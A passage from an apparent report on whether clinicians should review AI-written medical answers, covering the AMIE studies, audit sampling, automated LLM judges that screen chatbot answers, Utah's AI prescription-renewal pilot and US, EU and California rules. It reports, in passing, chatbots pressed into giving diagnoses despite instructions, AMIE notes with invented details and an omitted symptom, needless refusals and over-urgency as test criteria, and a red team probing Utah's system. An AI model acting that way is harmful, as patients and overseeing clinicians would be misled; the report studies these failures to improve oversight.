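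The chatbot begins with the main complaint, then asks about past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart, without showing the patient the list. It then summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will read the conversation.

A second program checks each of the chatbot's messages for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message up to three times if necessary. The researchers didn't trust instructions alone, because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, the chatbot replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

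A third program writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The note has the usual four parts: what the patient reports, measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician sees the complaint, full transcript, note and draft message on one screen. They can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

This design works best against overly specific advice, because the chatbot asks its questions before anyone recommends anything. But the proposed diagnosis and plan can still be overly specific or off-topic, and the physician reads them before forming an independent view. The wait is also a risk because the rule, taken literally, would stop the chatbot from telling someone to call an ambulance. A real service would need an exception for emergencies. The reviewing physicians complained that they had too few ways to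 escalate a case or contact the patient.

### What the AMIE study found

Actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had at most about five years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also worked by text, withheld advice, and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Other physicians then rated the results, and a language model scored the diagnoses and plans against the answer key.

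| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
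| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison favours AMIE because the researchers built the task around an AI system. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think, and those in the study had no training in withholding their opinions. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

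Raters found no definite breach of the rule against giving advice in any AMIE interview, but they noted a possible breach in 10%. Only one rater judged each interview, and what counts as advice is hard to judge. When three people labelled 1,309 messages from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80%.

Everyone did worst on the plans. Even AMIE's plans covered well under half of the steps in the answer key, so reviewers had many omissions to find. They often added tests or more urgent care and consistently corrected invented details. But their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Raters judged that reviewers failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases.

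This is one of the few direct tests of what review adds, because raters saw the notes both before and after editing. It doesn't show that review is useless, since AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room for edits to make them worse. Editing generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses, and follow-up plans improved for AMIE too. Average quality is also a poor measure of rare dangerous errors, which are the main reason to have a reviewer. In one case, AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could discover the omission only by reading the transcript.

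Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though this comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. The reviewers said in interviews that checking and editing the notes took considerable effort.

### From actors to real patients

Google next tried AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. The Lancet later published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

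This version relaxed the rule against advice by showing patients a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment and, if they asked, possible next steps. To compensate, a physician watched every chat live and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards, which is safer than later review but saves no time.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They commented in three, to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct a date. At least two of these comments concerned urgency, where a vague answer or an omission does the most harm. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

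AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, but ranked it first for only 56%. A patient who reads such a list may choose the wrong diagnosis, as participants in the British trial often did. The study had no comparison group. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

Doctors were supposed to read the transcript or a summary before seeing the patients. In 16 of 60 survey responses, they said they hadn't had a chance to. In 33 of the other 44, they said it helped them prepare, according to Live Well News. These patients had an appointment anyway, but in a service where the doctor's reading is the only check, an unread transcript would mean no review.

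A larger trial in China tested a similar system, PreA, which interviewed patients and wrote reports for specialists. The trial analysed 2,069 participants, according to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it, and patients rated communication more highly. The reports also suggested diagnoses and tests. Doctors may have saved some of the time by accepting those suggestions, and a shorter visit is safer only if the suggestions are sound or the doctor checks them.

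Google and Included Health are running a randomised study across the United States that compares conversational AI with standard virtual care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. The companies do not seem to have published results yet.

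### Answers go out and clinicians audit a sample

Some services already answer patients without prior review. Healthvana's chatbot has handled questions about logistics and prevention in a network of HIV clinics since January 2024. It tells patients that AI writes the answers and that human review is optional, according to *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence*.

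An auditor with the patient's messages and record can find all three faults, and unlike a busy reviewer can take time over each answer. The finding comes too late for that patient but can lead to a correction for later ones. An audit can also put a limit on how common harmful answers are. If a share *p* of all answers is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is approximately:

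*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of 300 answers contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were exactly 1%, only about one in 20 samples of that size would contain no harmful answers.

| Answers audited, none harmful | True rate probably below | Harmful answers still possible per million | Reading time at 28 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
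| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 47 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 23 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 233 hours |

Showing that a serious fault is rare requires auditing many more answers than detecting a common one. If a single answer among the 300 were harmful, the upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers would rise to about 1.6%. The Boston study had no safety stops in 100 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

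The formula assumes that auditors recognise every harmful answer. If they caught only a third, as doctors did with the planted faults, finding none in a sample of 300 would show only that the rate was below about 3%. The result also depends on the auditors' standard. At Penda Health in Kenya, outside doctors found potentially harmful advice from a tool that had passed the company's own audit, and a larger sample would not have resolved that disagreement.

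The sample must also be random. The result applies only to the system as it was when sampled, so auditors need a new sample whenever the model or its instructions change. They can read extra answers about children, pregnancy or medicines, where harm is more likely, but they then have to analyse each group separately or weight the results.

### Directing the reviewer's attention

Reviewers can use their time better if the system flags the answers that need review. One way to do this is to have the model abstain when it is uncertain and pass the question on. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on multiple-choice medical questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They removed important facts from some questions, gave others an option to abstain, and did both to a third set.

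Uncertainty was measured as the number of possible answers needed to have a 90% chance of including the right one. A model that needs one answer is confident, while a model that needs four is close to guessing. Giving models the option to abstain generally increased both uncertainty and abstention much more than removing the facts did. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step helped little.

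A developer should therefore give the model an explicit way to decline. But if adding that option affects abstention more than removing a fact from the question does, abstention is a crude signal of whether the model has enough information. The model will miss some gaps and send some questions to a clinician even though they contain enough information. Patients' questions also don't come with a list of answer options, so developers can't apply the same measure of uncertainty to them directly.

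Asking the patient questions first is more useful to a reviewer because it supplies the missing facts. A draft can also state what it assumes, for example "this dose is for an adult with normal kidney function who takes no blood thinners", so that the reviewer can check those assumptions against the record. Stating assumptions is a promising remedy for overly specific advice, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

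Links to sources let the reviewer confirm that a guideline recommends a drug. The reviewer also needs the patient's own words to judge whether the drug suits the patient, so AMIE's screen shows the transcript beside the note.

Shorter drafts would save reading time. One of the surgeons in India called the drafts a "maze of information", and the physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes often shortened them, including by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis. But those reasons can help a reviewer spot a mistake, as in the gallbladder case, so it makes more sense to keep them in the reviewer's note and leave them out of the patient's message.

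### Automated judges as screens

A second language model can read every answer and flag the doubtful ones. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested such a model on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange, then resolved their disagreements. The physicians rated 357 answers (28%) incorrect, a broad category that includes incomplete answers, missing information and needless referrals to emergency care.

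The judge assigned each exchange to one of four categories and agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). The table groups these categories into correct and incorrect.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

If clinicians had read only the flagged answers, they would have read 372 of the 1,285 (29%) and had the chance to correct 322 of the 357 faults (90%). The other 35 would have gone out without review, or about one in 26 of the answers the judge passed. The published figures don't show how dangerous those 35 were.

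That is a good result for a screen, but the judge and the chatbot ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may miss some of the same errors. Collaco and colleagues gave the judge its own collection of clinical guidance, which should reduce this problem. The 90% also covers both obvious failures, such as finding no information, and subtle ones. Fox and colleagues found that automated checkers are poor at noticing omissions. A judge is therefore more useful for choosing what clinicians read first than for deciding what they can ignore. The Mayo judge assessed answers after the event, so the study can't show whether clinicians would be less careful once a judge had passed an answer.

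### Does every answer need review?

This question has caused an open dispute in Utah, where it concerns repeat prescriptions rather than typed questions. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Healthesystems explains that physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug.

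In early results, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. They disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), and those renewals would have gone ahead if no physician had reviewed them first. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and said the company had rated the risk in these disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

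Utah's medical board wants the state's AI prescribing pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state replied that physicians still review every recommendation in the first phase (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). That reply doesn't address the later phases, when physicians won't review recommendations in advance. By October, the state's pilots included three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

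People who want every answer reviewed argue that a single wrong dose or missed emergency can harm a patient. A sorter, an abstaining model and an automated judge all miss some dangerous answers, and patients often can't recognise them. These people see the evidence that reviewers miss faults as a reason to give reviewers more time and better tools, since even a reviewer who catches a third of the unsafe drafts protects some patients.

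One argument against universal clinician review is the number of clinicians it would require. If clinicians spent 28 seconds reviewing one answer a week for each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions weekly, the work would occupy about 58,000 of them full-time. Cost and delay matter most to people who have trouble seeing a doctor. Utah's pilot is partly a response to provider shortages and cost, and Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Someone with no doctor may not benefit from a rule that requires review, or may turn to a public chatbot that has none. Clinicians also write harmful answers, and in the AMIE study their edits made some good diagnoses worse. Critics of universal review think the reviewers' misses suggest that it reassures people more than it protects them.

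The two sides are partly comparing unreviewed answers with different alternatives. A clinic's own patient may be able to get a reviewed answer an hour later, while someone without a doctor may have only a search engine. Reviewing every answer is easier to justify in the clinic, particularly when the answer tells a person what to take or how long they can wait, and harder to justify for a question about opening hours. How much harm universal review prevents is still unknown. Measuring this would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to reviewed or unreviewed answers and followed their health, including any harm from waiting, and no such trial seems to exist.

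## What laws and regulators require

Few laws in late 2026 require a clinician to read an AI-written answer before a patient acts on it. More often, a law waives some other requirement if a clinician reviews the answer, or is written on the assumption that one will. US medical device law exempts some software because a clinician can check its advice, and California lets a clinic leave the AI notice off a message that a licensed provider has read. Neither rule requires a clinician to review a public chatbot's answers.

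### Software for clinicians in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software meant to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
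- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the software works and which data and studies it relies on. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected information about the patient, which could help a doctor spot overly specific advice. But these recommendations aren't binding, and the condition requires only that the software let a doctor review the basis for its advice. The software doesn't become a device if the doctor never does so.

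A program that cites real studies can still count as a medical device. In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It counts as a device because the doctor can't read the full reports or see which studies best match the patient.

The FDA also considers the fourth condition unmet if a decision is critical and urgent, since the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It says that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that searches records for signs of stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician is therefore a device. The same reasoning would probably apply to much triage advice.

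The FDA's examples don't include draft replies to patients. The closest is a program that gathers possible care instructions for a clinician preparing discharge papers. That program is exempt if it meets the fourth condition. A draft reply with no sources or reasons would be harder to exempt, because the clinician wouldn't see the basis for the advice.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation generally counted as a device, so developers had a reason to offer a list. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms,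 recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A program that predicts the risk of future heart problems also qualifies, unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

This leniency could let through overly specific advice. Whether only one option is appropriate depends on facts about the patient that the software may not have. For example, an antibiotic can look like the only choice if the software has no record of the patient's allergy to it. In several of the FDA's examples, a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the output. The new policy therefore relies more on clinician review than the old one did, but the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can do this review.

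Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment.

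### Software that advises patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. According to the FDA, software meets the definition of a device if it gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, such as how much insulin a person with diabetes should take. Patients usually can't judge the basis of a medical recommendation, so the argument for exempting clinicians' software doesn't apply to software for patients.

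Public chatbots answer huge numbers of health questions without FDA clearance. One reason is that the agency chooses not to enforce medical device requirements for some low-risk software. Another is that software counts as a device only if its intended use is medical, which regulators judge largely from the maker's claims. OpenAI says it doesn't intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. This supports the case that ChatGPT isn't a device, but the FDA can also consider a product's design and marketing.

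Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress separately excluded software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims that the FDA accepts as general wellness, such as promoting a healthy weight or managing stress. A chatbot that suggests a walking plan could qualify. In the same conversation, it may also advise on whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin, which could not qualify because it concerns treatment.

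A device for patients does not automatically need clinician review, but its maker may have to include some to show that the device is safe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks with patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

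In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. In it, the FDA suggests judging risk by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

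Advice can rank as high-risk even if the software only produces text. According to Innolitics, the FDA's high-risk examples include advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain and how to adjust insulin, while advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low-risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific or personal, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that.

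This scale would flag many overly specific answers, but a vague one might look safe because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything, even though a vague answer about chest pain can be fatal. The proposed tests would partly correct for this by covering false confidence, follow-up questions, too much or too little urgency, and needless refusals. The agency is also considering whether patient-facing software carries more risk, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

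Clinicians would be involved mainly after a product goes on sale, when they would review samples of its answers. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for such monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money, strongly supports this trade. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

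Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### State laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, according to the text that the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) quotes. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. It also does not require the notice or instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who break the rules.

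AB 3030 therefore encourages clinician review without requiring it. If a clinician reviews the message, the patient may never learn that a machine drafted it. In the rough estimate from the experiments on draft replies, 47 of every 1,000 replies were still unsafe after review, and a California clinic could send all of them without a notice.

Some other states do require review. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI to suggest diagnoses or treatments from a patient's record have had to review the records the AI creates and tell the patient about the AI. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars therapists from letting AI make treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that a licensed professional hasn't reviewed and approved. Because the Texas rule is about records and the Illinois law covers only therapy, neither guarantees that a clinician reads every answer to a medical question.

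### Utah's waiver

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived those requirements for Doctronic's prescription renewals, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't normally waive federal law, so the pilot seems to depend on the FDA not intervening.

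The agreement requires clinician review at first and then reduces it in stages. Physicians check every renewal in the first two phases and only a random sample in the third, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic must demonstrate safety before moving to each new phase. The system must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can always request one. Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed the letter asking the state to suspend the pilot.

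The state plans to look at how often physicians agree with the system. But physicians who see a recommendation before deciding may agree partly because of automation bias, so high agreement could make physician review look less necessary than it is. A better test would have physicians decide some cases without seeing the recommendation. The state has also begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

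About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A language model sold as a symptom checker would therefore be a device, while the same model sold as a general assistant might not be. Regulators judge the manufacturer's intention from the label, the instructions and the advertising, so a disclaimer is little help if the advertising promises a diagnosis.

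The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2017 Snitem case that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA can exempt software that warns clinicians about drug interactions, so the same tool may be a medical device in the EU but not in the US.

EU device rules usually require an outside body to certify software that informs diagnosis or treatment. That requirement makes AI software "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. The Act does not require anyone to approve each answer before a patient sees it.

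As originally passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text for the binding date. A separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system starts on 2 August 2026. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device regulations don't generally require a clinician to approve answers either.

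### The same answer by three routes

Suppose the woman with the sore knee lives in California and receives the overly specific answer that she has osteoarthritis and should take 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day for two weeks. The law treats this answer differently depending on who sends it.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital portal, after review | Hospital portal, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
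| US device law | A device if the company intends it to give treatment advice | Exempt if the drafting software meets all four conditions | Probably a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| Notice under AB 3030 | No | No | Yes, with a way to reach a human |
| EU device law, if she lived there | Depends on the stated purpose | Probably a device | Probably a device |
| Clinician review | None | Before sending | None |
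| Whom she would probably sue | The company | The clinician and hospital, perhaps the developer | The hospital, perhaps the developer |

The advice is equally dangerous in all three cases. If the reviewer doesn't notice that nobody has asked about the patient's weight, her liver or a fall, the patient may trust the reviewed message most, because it comes from her own hospital, perhaps under her doctor's name, and carries no AI notice. The unreviewed message has a warning, but she won't learn from a general notice that the dose is the problem.

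### Does a duty to review ensure a real check?

Even if a legal duty ensures that a clinician opens the message, they may not notice what is missing, as the experiment with planted faults showed. AB 3030 doesn't define how carefully a provider has to read, so a nurse who spends five minutes with the patient's record and one who skims the draft in five seconds could both say they had reviewed it.

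In its guidance, the FDA says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Its remedy is to give clinicians enough time and information.

None of these rules requires a hospital to measure how many faults its reviewers catch. A regulator could require the hospital to put answers with known faults in a test inbox and report the results, or to limit how many drafts one clinician reviews in an hour. Either would cost money, and clinicians might resent the testing. Without such a measurement, a regulator can confirm only that the hospital assigned someone to review the answers.

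### Who is liable when a reviewer misses an error

In the United States, a clinician who sends a draft is generally responsible for it. A malpractice court would ask whether a reasonably careful colleague would have sent the same message, and the hospital is usually also liable for its employees' negligence. The developer's liability is less certain because the developer can argue that the clinician made the final decision, and contracts often shift risk to the buyer.

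That argument uses the reviewer to shield a company from liability for its software's error. AB 2575, a California bill, proposed to bar defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defense that a health worker failed to override it, according to a California Legislature analysis. The bill would also protect workers from retaliation when they override the software. It would give developers and hospitals a stronger reason to prevent faults at the source, which makes sense if reviewers miss most of them. The objection is that a company could have to pay for harm that a careful clinician would easily have prevented, and might withdraw useful tools.

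The EU's revised product liability directive takes a similar approach for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't reduce a developer's liability to an injured person when someone else, such as a careless reviewer, also contributed to the harm.

If no clinician reviews the answer, the patient may be able to hold only the company responsible. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Stanford's Michelle Mello is concerned that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm from its products. Courts don't always enforce such terms, particularly for personal injury, but a patient might have to sue to find out whether they are enforceable.
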